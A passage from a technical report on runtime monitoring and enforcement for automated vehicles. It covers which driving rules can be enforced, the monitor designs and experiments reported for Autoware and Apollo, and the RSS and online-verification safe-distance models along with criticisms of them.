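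An enforcer that can brake can enforce the rule "stop within 3 seconds of red" at speeds up to about 65 km/h, because braking at 6 m/s² for three seconds reduces the car's speed by 18 m/s. At 40 km/h the car needs only 1.9 seconds to stop, so the enforcer can wait about one second for the planner to react before braking. At 100 km/h the car needs 4.6 seconds, so it can no longer comply once the light changes. To prevent this violation, the enforcer would have to keep the car below about 65 km/h wherever a light might turn red.

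Ligatti and colleagues studied enforcers that can insert and suppress any event, which they call *edit automata*. An edit automaton withholds the program's actions while the program continues as if they had happened. Once the withheld actions form a sequence that satisfies the rule, it releases them all. It can enforce every safety property, some liveness properties and some rules that are neither. More precisely, it can enforce exactly the *infinite renewal* properties, for which an infinite trace satisfies the rule if and only if infinitely many of its finite prefixes do, provided that doing nothing complies and a program can check whether any finite trace complies.

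A parked car could use this method to install map updates under the rule that it never leaves an update half installed. The enforcer holds the pieces and installs them only when the last one has arrived. The rule is not a safety property, because a half-installed update violates it but the next piece may repair the violation. A mechanism that could only accept a piece or halt would have to reject the first piece.

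Falcone and colleagues define the same class differently and call its members *response* properties. They count a rule as enforceable if every endless trace that breaks it has a longest correct beginning, which the enforcer can release before it blocks the rest. The rule "from some point on, stay in the right-hand lane for good" fails this test. A car that changes lanes forever breaks the rule, but each time it returns to the right-hand lane, its trace so far is correct again, so the trace has no longest correct beginning.

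The rule "every takeover request eventually gets a reply" passes the test for enforceability, although it is not monitorable. The enforcer withholds each request until the reply arrives and then releases both, so its output never contains an unanswered request. But a driver cannot reply to a request that never reached them. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge this limitation with the example of an email, which a mechanism cannot simulate sending while it waits for the answer. They call such actions unsuppressible and add that the method also fails for actions whose effect depends on when they happen.

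In a moving car, an enforcer can rarely withhold an action and release it later without changing its effect. A braking command withheld for half a second at 14 m/s takes effect seven metres further down the road, where it may no longer be enough. The enforcer also cannot pretend to the planner that the car has braked, because the next position reading would show that it had not slowed. Holding events back is therefore a reasonable option at a standstill but a poor one in traffic, so an enforcer for driving cannot use much of the extra power of edit automata.

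*Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues, 2016) starts from the restriction that an enforcer may neither halt the system nor delay an event. It deals with systems that react to their surroundings in regular steps. The enforcer can only edit events, because it must immediately release exactly one for each one it receives and cannot take back what it has released.

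Such an enforcer needs an acceptable replacement at every step, and a safety property does not guarantee one. A rule may allow a state from which every possible next step is a violation. Pinisetty and colleagues make such rules enforceable by removing these dead ends, so that the enforcer avoids them. Removing one may turn an earlier state into a dead end, so they repeat the process until none remain. If this removes the starting state as well, the rule cannot be enforced.

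Their enforcer edits messages in both directions, including the program's inputs, and its soundness covers only the edited trace. In a car, an enforcer could change "green" to "red" in the planner's input to make the car brake, but this would not change the light itself. A guarantee about the road has to refer to the real light and the car's real position, and treat them as events that the enforcer can only observe.

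### "No collision" and recoverable states

"Never collide" is a safety property, and a monitor with suitable sensors can detect every violation. But a collision can happen because another car brakes, swerves or runs into the back of a stationary car. The enforcer can observe these events but not prevent them, so the rule as stated is not enforceable under the conditions of Basin and colleagues.

An enforcer can do something slightly different. It can keep the car in *recoverable* states, from which the car can still avoid a collision whatever other road users do within stated assumptions. A set of states R has this quality if it meets two conditions:

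```
1. No state in R is a collision.
2. In every state in R, the car has an action such that every next state
   that others can bring about, within the assumptions, is also in R.
```

An enforcer can guarantee the rule "never leave R". If the planner's command might take the car out of R, the enforcer replaces it with one that does not, and the second condition guarantees that such a command exists. The definition of R already allows for everything other road users may do, so only the car's own commands can take it out of R, and the enforcer controls those. This is the same idea as discarding dead ends, with other drivers included. It is also an example of Schneider's point about strict rules, because the enforcer will sometimes intervene when the situation would have ended well anyway.

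Whether a state is recoverable depends on how the vehicles are assumed to behave. In the cruise-control example in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, the following car must stay more than 10 metres behind the car ahead, which is assumed to drive at a constant 50 km/h. The following car can brake at no more than 3 m/s². At 72 km/h, it loses about 6 metres of the gap while it slows to 50 km/h, so any gap above about 16 metres is recoverable. If the car ahead may instead brake to a standstill at 6 m/s², it stops in about 16 metres while the following car needs about 67, so the gap must start above about 61 metres to stay above 10. A gap of 30 metres is therefore recoverable under the first assumption but not under the second.

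Without assumptions about other road users, no state is recoverable, since even a parked car can be hit. With assumptions, the guarantee lasts only as long as other road users keep to them. A monitor can also check whether they do. Aceto and colleagues mention work by Cimatti and others in which the monitor treats a failed assumption differently from a rule violation. After a crash, this would help to show whether the enforcer was faulty or another driver did something the enforcer's designers had ruled out.

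Enforcing the red-light rule also requires an assumption about the length of the yellow phase. Crossing the stop line is the car's own action, but the car cannot always avoid it. A car at 14 m/s that brakes at 3 m/s² needs 33 metres to stop. If the light could switch straight from green to red, the car would have to slow down for every green light. With a three-second yellow phase, the car can cover 42 metres before the red, so at any distance it can either stop or pass in time, as long as the road ahead is clear. With a one-second yellow phase it covers only 14 metres, so a car between 14 and 33 metres from the line when the light changes can do neither and will break the rule.

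*Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* gives a general condition for enforcing rules written as hybrid automata. A hybrid automaton is a set of driving modes, with equations for how speed and distance change in each mode and limits on when the car may be in it. Such a rule is enforceable if, in every allowed state, some action leads to another allowed state. As in the theory of Basin and colleagues, a program must also be able to do the necessary calculations, which restricts the approach to simpler kinds of hybrid automata.

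Read literally, the condition is too weak because every rule meets it. The paper allows a "stutter" action in every allowed state, which continues the previous command and changes nothing at that instant, so the car is still in an allowed state. If the following car is travelling at 72 km/h with a gap of 10.1 metres, the gap is allowed and the stutter action is available. But the car will break the rule less than a fiftieth of a second later, and braking at 3 m/s² would not prevent it. The condition needs to require an action after which the car can *remain* in allowed states as time passes, which is what recoverability means. The paper's example partly makes up for this weakness by taking the limits of each driving mode from a curve of permitted speed against distance. Its enforcer stops the car from accelerating once the gap is below 100 metres, long before the 10-metre limit.

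### Eight driving rules

In the table, a rule is "monitorable" if a monitor can reach a final verdict on it during the drive, and "enforceable" if an enforcer that can brake, steer and block commands, but not delay them, can enforce it.

| Rule | Monitorable? | Enforceable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never exceed the speed limit | yes | yes, with advance notice | The car controls its own speed, but the enforcer must learn of a lower limit while there is still room to slow down. |
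| Do not start a lane change for 3 seconds after an alarm | yes | yes | The enforcer only has to refuse a command. Halting is enough. |
| Stop within 3 seconds of the light turning red | yes | only at low enough speeds | Time cannot be held back, so halting the software is useless. An enforcer that brakes at 6 m/s² succeeds up to about 65 km/h. |
| Never cross the stop line on red | yes | yes, under an assumption | The enforcer can only observe the light, so the yellow phase must be long enough for the car to stop or pass. |
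| Never collide | yes | not as it stands | Other road users can cause a collision. "Never leave the recoverable states" is enforceable, under assumptions about them. |
| Eventually arrive | arrival only | no | Arrival settles the rule, but a car that has not arrived may still do so. A blocked road is outside the enforcer's control. |
| Every takeover request eventually gets a reply | no | no | The reply may always still come, and the enforcer cannot reply for the driver. |
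| Keep the fleet's average wait at junctions below ten seconds | no | no | The rule concerns many drives together, and no single trace satisfies or violates it. |

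## Monitors that only observe

A monitor can reach a verdict on five of the eight rules in the table above while the car is still driving if it receives the right signals often enough and in the right order, which depends largely on how engineers connect it to the car. Since the monitor does not intervene in the driving, its verdict is useful only if someone acts on it, sometimes within a few seconds.

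### From messages to a verdict

For "never cross the stop line while the light is red", a monitor repeats five steps:

1. It collects copies of the messages that contain the car's position and the colour of the light.
2. It sorts them by the time at which the sensors took their readings, and pairs each position with the colour at that moment.
3. It calculates any signal that the rule needs and no message contains. Here that is the distance to the stop line, which it works out from the position and a map.
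4. It updates the verdict. If the distance goes from positive to negative while the light is red, the verdict becomes false.
5. It reports the verdict, ideally with the messages from the surrounding seconds so that an engineer can check it.

*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) follows much the same steps for the part of Autoware that keeps the car on its planned trajectory. Ishii wrote a computer-checked proof that an idealised car stays on course for its next target point as long as its steering and acceleration satisfy certain conditions. The monitor checks whether Autoware's real commands satisfy them. It needed the planned speed at the target point, which the steering controller did not publish, so Ishii changed the controller's code. A script then matched two log files by timestamp, converted positions into coordinates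 centred on the car, and checked the conditions at every step.

Ishii ran 163 routes in each of two simulators and cut the drives into short stretches, each with its own target point. With tolerances of 0.2 metres and 0.8 m/s, the car reached the target in every stretch that satisfied all the conditions. In the simpler simulator, the monitor found a broken condition in 6.8% of stretches, and the car missed its target in most of these (5.7% of all stretches). With a looser speed tolerance of 3.2 m/s, the monitor raised alarms in 6% of stretches, but the car still reached the target in three quarters of those.

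### Listener or proxy

Ishii could change the controller because Autoware is open source, but car makers buy many components as closed products and cannot add code to them. In 2015, a monitor called EgMon avoided this problem on an autonomous research vehicle by reading only the messages on the vehicle's network. It turned the messages into true-or-false statements and checked them against rules with deadlines, looking for violations as early as possible. In logs from tests of the vehicle, it found violations of several safety requirements. *Runtime Monitoring for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2015), a doctoral thesis on the same problem, adds proofs that the monitoring algorithms are correct and a template for arguing that engineers can safely connect the monitor to a vehicle. It also replays recorded network traffic in real time to show that the monitor can keep up.

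A monitor that only listens to the network has access only to the messages that components send each other. If a camera unit identifies the traffic light internally and sends out only a braking request, the light's colour never appears on the network, and the monitor cannot determine whether the car obeyed the red-light rule.

The alternative is a proxy, which receives each message from the sender and passes it on, as ROSMonitoring does when it filters messages.

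| | Passive listener | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Delay to the driving system | None, if the monitor has its own processor | Every message waits for the proxy |
| Lost messages | The monitor may miss a message that the controller received | The monitor judges every message it forwards, but may itself lose some |
| If the monitor crashes | The verdicts stop | The messages stop, and the car needs a fallback |

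A listener is usually better for pure observation, since a proxy adds a point of failure between the planner and the brakes. A proxy makes more sense if engineers also want to block messages. *RV-ECU* presents a prototype monitoring unit that combines the two approaches. The unit monitors the vehicle network for violations of safety rules and can correct simple ones itself, but for harder ones it needs special message-sending software in the car's other control units.

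### Wrong verdicts from a correct rule

Suppose the light turns red at 10.00 seconds and a car travelling at 14 m/s crosses the line at 10.05. The position message takes 0.01 seconds to reach the monitor, but the light detector needs 0.12 seconds to process an image. If the monitor orders events by arrival time, the car appears to cross at 10.06, before the light turns red at 10.12, and the verdict is "satisfied". If it orders them by when the readings were taken, the verdict is correctly "violated", but the monitor must wait about 0.12 seconds for images still being processed. This delay hardly matters if the verdict is only logged, but the car travels 1.7 metres during it.

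Sampling adds another uncertainty. If the camera takes ten images a second, one image may show a yellow light and the next a red one. If a car crosses the stop line in the tenth of a second between them, the monitor cannot determine whether it crossed legally.

A monitor can also miss an event that happens between samples. Ishii's monitor has to detect whether the car passes within 0.2 metres of its target point. The controller runs about every 0.03 seconds, and at 14 m/s the car moves 0.42 metres in that time, so it can pass straight through the 0.4-metre-wide circle without a single sample inside it. The script therefore checks whether a straight line between neighbouring samples crosses the circle.

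Designers must decide how a monitor handles missing signals. If a truck hides the traffic light for a second, a monitor that keeps the last known colour, green, may miss a crossing on red. A monitor that assumes red may report a violation that never happened. Marking that second as undecided is accurate but gives an engineer less information. *Runtime Monitoring for Uncertain Times*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, includes a method for making sure that a monitor can still evaluate a rule when it receives messages over an unreliable channel.

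Whole drives can be missing too. In Ishii's experiment, 7 of the 163 routes in one simulator and 19 in the other left no log because planning or control had failed. An earlier version of the paper counted 41 routes in the second simulator as failures, presumably because of a fault in the software that ran the batch. Ishii excludes the failed routes, which is reasonable for testing whether the monitor's verdicts are sound. But the exclusion makes Autoware look better, because drives tended to fail on unusually tight bends.

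### A monitor for the amber light

If the yellow phase is short, there is a stretch of road where a car can neither stop comfortably nor pass in time. Traffic engineers call it the *dilemma zone*. In the earlier example with a one-second yellow, it runs from 14 to 33 metres before the line.

Aniculaesei and Elhajji (2025), in *Runtime Monitoring Approach to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights*, built a monitor for this case, with rules derived from the Vienna Convention, the treaty behind most European traffic law. It estimates the distance to the light from camera and laser-scanner data and compares it with two thresholds, the shortest distance for a safe stop and the longest distance from which the car can still pass on amber. The rules are:

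- If the light is red or amber and the car is exactly at the safe stopping distance, brake progressively.
- If the light changes from green to amber and the car is in the dilemma zone, brake hard.
- If the light changes from green to amber and the car is close enough to pass, drive on.

The verdicts switch the car between driving modes, so the complete system is an enforcer as this report uses the term, although the paper calls it a monitor.

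The second rule is stricter than the Convention, which lets a car pass an amber light if it cannot stop safely. Even so, the rule does not always prevent a crossing. A car braking at 6 m/s² from 14 m/s needs a little over 16 metres to stop, so if it starts braking 15 metres from the line, it will still cross it.

The rules are also hard to apply to sampled data. At this speed, the distance falls by 1.4 metres between readings if a monitor takes ten a second, so a reading will almost never show the car exactly at the stopping distance. The program therefore uses an inequality with a tolerance. The second and third rules need a reading of green followed directly by one of amber. If the detector loses the light for a single reading in between, neither rule applies. Aniculaesei and Elhajji assume that the system detects this change reliably, and leave missed changes to future work.

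The code printed in the paper differs from the rules in more important ways. For the first rule, it tests for red and for red-and-amber, the phase just before green, but not for amber alone. For the second rule, one piece of code sets the variable "valid" to true when the car is inside the dilemma zone, and another requests emergency braking when "valid" is false. Unless other code corrects this, the car would brake hard outside the zone and not inside it.

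The experiments would probably not have exposed such a mistake. They ran in a simulator, with a manually controlled car instead of a driving system. In 100 runs at target speeds of 30, 50 and 70 km/h, the car never broke the rules and the monitor reacted within 65 milliseconds. But the car was approaching a red light in these runs, so they did not test the dilemma zone. In a second experiment, with one run at each of 27 distances, the monitor detected every relevant light up to 76 metres away and none beyond. Within 25 metres it also wrongly treated lights for other lanes as relevant, and within 10 metres it did so with three or four at a time.

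Proofs can rule out coding errors like these. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes how Rizaldi and colleagues wrote traffic-rule checkers and proved the code correct.

### Monitors on complete driving systems

Aniculaesei and Elhajji's monitor has its own traffic-light detector. Most monitors for Apollo and Autoware instead use the messages that the modules already exchange, so errors in perception affect them too. Some newer driving systems are *end-to-end*, meaning that a single neural network turns sensor data into a trajectory. Such a system may not publish a list of objects or the colour of the light, in which case a monitor needs another source for this information.

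Jian and colleagues avoided the problem by observing from outside. They put their traffic-law monitor in the boots of 20 automated cars at a national competition in China. The cars drove on real roads among virtual traffic, in 15 scenarios designed to provoke violations. The monitor received the trajectories of the car and the virtual vehicles, so it did not have to detect anything itself. More than half of the systems failed to give way properly, for example to pedestrians on crossings or to emergency vehicles, and 85% crossed lane markings illegally. Experts confirmed the monitor's findings. On an ordinary road, the monitor would have to estimate the positions of other vehicles, which would make its results less reliable.

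*SENTIL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) presents a monitor that allows for uncertain sensor readings. It can check rules such as "the probability of keeping a safe distance over the next ten seconds must exceed 0.99". The monitor uses calibration data to estimate how far off a sensor's readings tend to be, generates many possible true values for each new reading, and counts how many meet the condition. By the bound the paper uses, estimating a probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 samples.

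The monitor ran on a 55-dollar computer in a car on public roads and checked 60 rules 85 times a second for two hours. It reported 23 violations in 87 kilometres, or about one every four kilometres. Three occurred during merges in dense traffic, when the estimated probability of avoiding a collision fell below its threshold. The verdicts alone do not show whether poor driving, a noisy sensor or an overly strict threshold caused a violation, so someone has to look at the recordings.

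Other monitors run in simulators. *Safety Analysis of Automated Driving Platforms Using Digital Twin Simulation* connects Apollo to a driving simulator and a monitor whose rules come from two road-vehicle safety standards. *EvoEye* (2026) trains a monitor for Apollo to predict safety violations, and uses simulation to improve it further. *EvoEye* counts a crash as detected if the monitor gives a set number of warnings in a row beforehand. This filters out isolated false warnings, but a run of warnings that ends just before the crash counts as much as one that ends three seconds earlier.

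### When a person has to act

The simplest response to a monitor's verdict is to log it. If the recorded messages show that the driving software was at fault, the log entry becomes a bug report, which need not be handled immediately. A monitor can also alert a person, which falls between logging and enforcement. Some systems reject a plan when the monitor finds a violation, or let a safety supervisor take over, and both of these are enforcement.

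Monitoring matters most from Level 3 of driving automation. At this level, the car drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver may stop watching the road but must take over on request. *Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring* (Castelino, Rothemann and colleagues) points out that from Level 3 on, the system itself must detect when it reaches its limits so that a fallback can take over. UN Regulation No. 157, which has covered automated lane keeping since 2021, gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request before the car begins stopping, except after a severe failure. At 60 km/h, a car travels 167 metres in ten seconds.

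Ten seconds may well be enough for a driver who is awake and looking up, but too short for one who is asleep. The regulation therefore requires the car to stop itself if the driver does not respond, so a handover request cannot replace a fallback.

At a traffic light the driver would not get ten seconds. The amber-light monitor detects the light at 76 metres, which a car at 70 km/h covers in under four seconds. A monitor that reads the planned trajectory gives more warning, but still leaves only about six seconds for a comfortable stop in the example from the first section. If the driver took the full ten seconds, the car would already be in the junction. Handover is better suited to situations that can be foreseen well in advance, such as the end of the motorway or a closed road on the map.

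According to Aniculaesei and Elhajji, Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving also requires a technical supervisor to monitor a driverless vehicle's operation continuously. The supervisor can stop the vehicle remotely or authorise a particular manoeuvre. Authorising a manoeuvre works best when the car is stationary, for example behind a broken-down lorry on a road with a solid line, because the supervisor has time to study the scene. A supervisor who has to prevent a red-light violation has only a few seconds, and less time than a driver would because the video arrives with a delay.

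### Records, reports and fleets

Regulation No. 157 also requires a data recorder. It stores when the driver switches the system on or off, when the system asks the driver to take over, and when the car makes an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or begins to stop by itself. These entries are meant to show who was driving, and they do not record whether the car obeyed the speed limit or the traffic lights. The regulation also requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents in service and to report critical ones to the authority that approved the vehicle.

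In 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered manufacturers and operators of automated vehicles to report certain crashes. A car that runs a red light without hitting anything does not have to be reported. Jian and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that oversight was still catching up with the technology, often by responding to incidents with mandatory reports, investigations and recalls. One of their examples is the American robotaxi company Waymo. NHTSA opened an investigation in 2025 into how Waymo's cars behave around stopped school buses, and a recall over school-bus violations followed.

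A monitor in every car could find such a pattern before anyone complains. Waymo's cars made more than 14 million trips in 2025. If a fault leads to a violation once in 100,000 trips, the fleet would produce about 140 examples a year, while 1,000 test drives would have a 1% chance of including even one. Engineers can use each recording to see what the planner did and to test the repaired version. But the monitors can detect only violations of written rules, and only where the cars receive the necessary signals.

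*RV-ECU* proposes adding rules to cars already sold, and uses past recalls as case studies. Repairing the driving software can take longer. China, for example, has required regulatory approval for upgrades to automated-driving software since 2025. A new monitoring rule doesn't change how the car drives, so regulators might accept it sooner, and the manufacturer could count violations while the repair awaits approval.

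## When an intervention must begin: safe distance and worst-case prediction

An enforcer can prevent a collision only while the car is in a recoverable state, so it has to determine which states are recoverable. For a car following another in the same lane, it can do this by comparing the two cars' stopping distances. In busier traffic, it has to compute everywhere other road users could be over the next few seconds and check that the car can still avoid a collision.

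### Two stopping distances

A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v covers v²/2b before it stops. Suppose the car in front brakes to a standstill without warning, and the car behind does the same after a delay of ρ seconds. The car behind covers v_r·ρ during the delay and v_r²/2b while braking, and the car in front covers v_f²/2b. If the gap is d at the start and at least g metres must remain at the end, then:

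```
d + v_f²/2b − v_r·ρ − v_r²/2b  ≥  g

so   v_r  ≤  −b·ρ + √( b²ρ² + 2b(d − g) + v_f² )
```

In the cruise-control example from the section on enforceable rules, the lead car drove at 13.89 m/s (50 km/h) and the car behind had to stay 10 metres back. With a gap of 95 metres, the highest safe speeds for the car behind are:

| Braking rate of both cars | Delay | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
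| 6 m/s² | none | 34.8 m/s (125 km/h) |
| 6 m/s² | 1 second | 29.3 m/s (106 km/h) |
| 3 m/s² | 1 second | 23.7 m/s (85 km/h) |

On the slippery road in the last row, the lead car's stopping distance also grows, from 16 metres to 32, which helps the faster car behind. But the stopping distance of the car behind grows by much more.

An enforcer that assumes 6 m/s² of braking on such a road allows 29.3 m/s, which is too fast. If the lead car then brakes as hard as it can, the car behind hits it at about 16.5 m/s (60 km/h), after the lead car has stopped.

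The same formula gives the latest moment at which an intervention can begin. If the car behind drives at 20 m/s, it gains 6.1 metres on the lead car every second. With brakes that deliver 6 m/s² and a delay of one second, it needs a gap of 47 metres, so the enforcer can wait another 7.8 seconds before intervening. With brakes that deliver 3 m/s², it needs 65 metres and the enforcer can wait only 5 seconds. An enforcer that assumes 6 m/s² when the brakes deliver only 3 m/s² would therefore intervene almost three seconds too late.

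### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give a more general version of this calculation. The three work for Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and they call their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Its minimum distance to a car in front is:

```
d_min = max( 0,  v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max) )
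```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v_r, v_f | speeds of the rear and front car |
| ρ | response time of the rear car |
| a | the most that the rear car may accelerate during the response time |
| b_min | the least that the rear car will brake afterwards |
| b_max | the most that the front car will brake |

If a is zero and both braking rates are equal, this formula reduces to the earlier one without the extra 10 metres. At 29.3 m/s behind the same lead car, it gives 85 metres. If the rear car might be accelerating at 2 m/s² when the lead car brakes, the distance rises to 96 metres. If, in addition, the rear car can only be relied on to brake at 4 m/s² while the lead car might brake at 8 m/s², it rises to 141 metres.

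RSS also defines how the car must respond to a dangerous situation, meaning a gap smaller than d_min. For the first ρ seconds the car may do anything except accelerate at more than a. After that it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and a stationary car must not set off while the situation is still dangerous. An enforcer that follows RSS doesn't need to restrict the planner until the last moment before the situation becomes dangerous, which Mobileye calls the "danger threshold".

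The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions uses induction over the dangerous situations. Each one begins at the edge of the safe distance. By the definition of d_min, the required response gets the car out of the situation without a collision, so the next one also begins at the edge of the safe distance. The enforcer therefore needs only the current speeds and gap, and does not have to simulate the rest of the drive.

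The car can also consider each other vehicle separately and obey the strictest resulting limit on its acceleration. This works because the required response never makes a car speed up. If a car had to accelerate away from a vehicle approaching fast from behind, a car between two others might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

RSS does not promise that the car will never be in a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point to a car on a motorway with vehicles on all sides, which can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. Avoiding every such position would mean staying in the car park. Their promise is that the car will never *cause* a crash, and it rests on an interpretation of the duty of care in tort law, the duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. They summarise it in five rules:

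- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on right of way.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another.

In a crash, whoever failed to respond properly to the dangerous situation is responsible. If every road user responded properly and stayed within the assumed limits, there would be no crashes.

The usefulness of the guarantee depends on the constants. It no longer holds if the lead car brakes harder than b_max, so a higher b_max covers more vehicles. But it also lengthens every gap, and with an infinite b_max the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were stationary. For two cars at 50 km/h and a response time of one second, the safe distance is 14 metres if both cars brake at 6 m/s² and the following car doesn't accelerate before braking. It rises to 34 metres if the following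 car accelerates at 2 m/s² during the response time and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the lead car brakes at 8 m/s². In city traffic, other drivers would keep filling a gap that long. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because choosing them means deciding what drivers may expect of each other.

### Objections to RSS

Some early critics suspected that RSS, a model built around blame, mainly protects manufacturers from liability. In *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, Mobileye's chief executive, Shashua (2017), called this a misunderstanding. Under RSS, an automated car with a green light would be at fault if it hit a vehicle that had run a red light and was blocking the junction. RSS also lets the car break a traffic law, for example by crossing a solid line, if this avoids a collision without causing another. It does not let the car choose a milder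 collision over a worse one, because the software might miss something important, such as a baby in the other car's back seat.

Shashua also challenged critics to find an accident in which applying RSS would put the blame on the wrong party. Mobileye had found none among 37 crash types from an NHTSA study, which cover 99.4% of about six million crashes.

The reply answers the liability charge fairly well, because a car that must avoid avoidable collisions has to do more than avoid blame. The comparison with crash types is weaker evidence than it seems, because it tests whether RSS assigns blame as people would and gives little evidence of how often cars that follow RSS would crash. Shashua offers no data for his belief that a well-engineered automated car could cause a thousand times fewer collisions than human drivers. The exception for solid lines also makes an enforcer harder to build,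 because a separate rule against crossing solid lines could block the escape unless the specification ranks the two.

Shashua also argued that machines always know their reaction time and braking power. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) disagreed in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, although Weast worked for Intel, which owned Mobileye. They list many things that can unexpectedly reduce a car's braking, including overheated brakes, water from a puddle, and worn or cold tyres. On a road with a friction coefficient of 0.3, roughly that of packed snow, a car can brake at about 2.9 m/s² on the level and 2.5 m/s² on a 5% descent. Steering through a bend uses some of that grip. The lead car's braking limit is even harder to know, because its owner may have fitted better brakes or tyres.

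Koopman and colleagues also found a gap in the formula, which compares only where the two vehicles stop. Suppose both travel at 20 m/s and the one in front, a lorry, brakes at 4 m/s² and stops after 50 metres. The car behind responds after one second, brakes at 8 m/s² and stops after 45 metres. Because 45 is less than 50, the formula gives a minimum distance of zero. But two seconds after the lorry starts braking, the car has closed the distance between them by 4 metres, so it must start at least 4 metres behind to avoid a collision. They add a term for the smallest distance between the vehicles during braking.

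The original proof assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear one, so it does not cover this case. An engineer could easily create the case by following Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' suggestion to set a higher b_min for automated cars, because they brake better than human drivers, and also entering a realistic b_max for lorries. The formula would still return a distance, even though the proof no longer applies.

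*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that the RSS rule for following distances prevents collisions as long as its assumptions hold. It is hard to choose constants that hold on the road without making the car far too cautious, since a distance that is safe on an icy hill is much longer than necessary on flat, dry tarmac. Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing driving conditions into many small classes, each with its own strict bounds and its own proof. The remaining uncertainty is then whether the car has correctly identified the class it is in, which is a smaller problem and easier to study. But if the car mistakes ice for a wet road, it relies on a proof that doesn't cover the actual conditions.

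### Predicting everything that others may lawfully do

A following distance covers the vehicle ahead, but not a pedestrian at the kerb or a car about to turn across the lane. *Online verification* handles these by checking each plan, during the drive, against all the movements that others might make. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, tested an early version on an automated car. Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff followed with a study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020, and Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe the procedure in detail:

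1. Any planner proposes a trajectory, which is usually comfortable and free of collisions if others behave as expected.
2. For each other road user and each moment, the verifier computes every place that the road user could occupy without breaking traffic rules or physical limits. This is a *reachable set* on the road.
3. The verifier finds the last point on the planned trajectory from which the car can still escape, wherever the others are within their sets. The time until then is the *time-to-react*.
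4. From that point, it computes a *fail-safe trajectory*, which avoids all the sets and ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a suitable place.
5. If this succeeds, the car may follow the plan up to that point, with the fail-safe trajectory attached. If it fails, the car keeps following the last trajectory that the verifier accepted, including its fail-safe ending.

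The car starts at a standstill, which is safe. After that it always has a complete safe trajectory, either a new one or the previous one. In normal driving it never reaches the fail-safe part, because the verifier accepts a new plan before then.

The sets grow quickly. Ignoring any speed limit, a car at 10 m/s that can brake or accelerate at up to 5 m/s² will be between 7.5 and 12.5 metres further on after one second, and between 10 and 30 metres after two. Few useful plans avoid such sets for ten seconds, so the verifier lets the plan cross them later on, as long as the automated car can still take evasive action when it reaches the time-to-react.

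Swerving can let an intervention begin later. Pek and Althoff's settings include a 0.3-second delay, braking at 4 m/s² and a very hard swerve of 8 m/s² into a lane 3.5 metres away. At 13.9 m/s, the car needs 28 metres to stop before a stationary obstacle but only 17 to swerve around it. Below about 7.5 m/s, braking takes less room. The verifier chooses braking where possible, and a swerve only if the other lane is also free of reachable sets.

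Pek and Althoff's method calculates following distance with the RSS formula, without the acceleration term. It assumes that other vehicles can brake at least as hard as the vehicle it controls, which excludes the case of the lorry. Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for relying on other drivers to follow common-sense rules, but the same criticism applies to their method, which relies on others to follow traffic law. The more important difference from RSS is that their method checks a whole trajectory against everyone nearby and prepares the escape in advance.

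### Tests on a real car

Pek and Althoff ran 127 experiments with a BMW 7 Series, and the car stayed safe in all of them. In one, they replaced the planner with a malicious one that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. The car accelerated towards a foam dummy vehicle in its lane until the verifier's fail-safe trajectory stopped it directly in front of the dummy. In another, a simulated vehicle cut in and braked hard, and the car swerved onto the hard shoulder. In a third, it swerved around a foam pedestrian whose movement was simulated. Verification took 13 to 26 milliseconds in these three cases. The moving road users existed only in the car's software, so the experiments tested planning and driving much better than the car's ability to see traffic.

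To see how often the verifier would intervene in ordinary traffic, Pek and Althoff also recorded four drives by a human on a 17-kilometre route near Munich and checked the driver's inputs afterwards. On the drive with the most interventions, the verifier approved 6,056 of 6,157 situations. They examined the other 101 by hand:

| Reason for intervening | Cases | Pek and Althoff's judgement |
|---|---|---|
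| The driver was too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | justified |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | justified |
| A pedestrian suddenly stepped onto the road | 3 | justified |
| The prediction did not include right-of-way rules | 33 | unjustified |
| The solver failed to find a trajectory | 14 | unjustified |
| A vehicle drove off the edge of the map | 7 | unjustified |

The judgement on uncertainty makes sense for a verifier that has to guarantee safety, but it is debatable because a passenger would have seen the car brake for no visible reason. Without these 18 cases, fewer than a third of the interventions responded to a visible danger. However, most interventions would have been mild. The longest unjustified one lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by about 30%. Prediction and fail-safe planning together took 36 milliseconds on average, fast enough to check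 more than twenty plans a second.

The 2020 study relied on simulations modelled on everyday traffic. In the Technical University of Munich's press release *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, Althoff says the module prevented accidents without any loss of driving performance.

### Does the car have to avoid the whole set?

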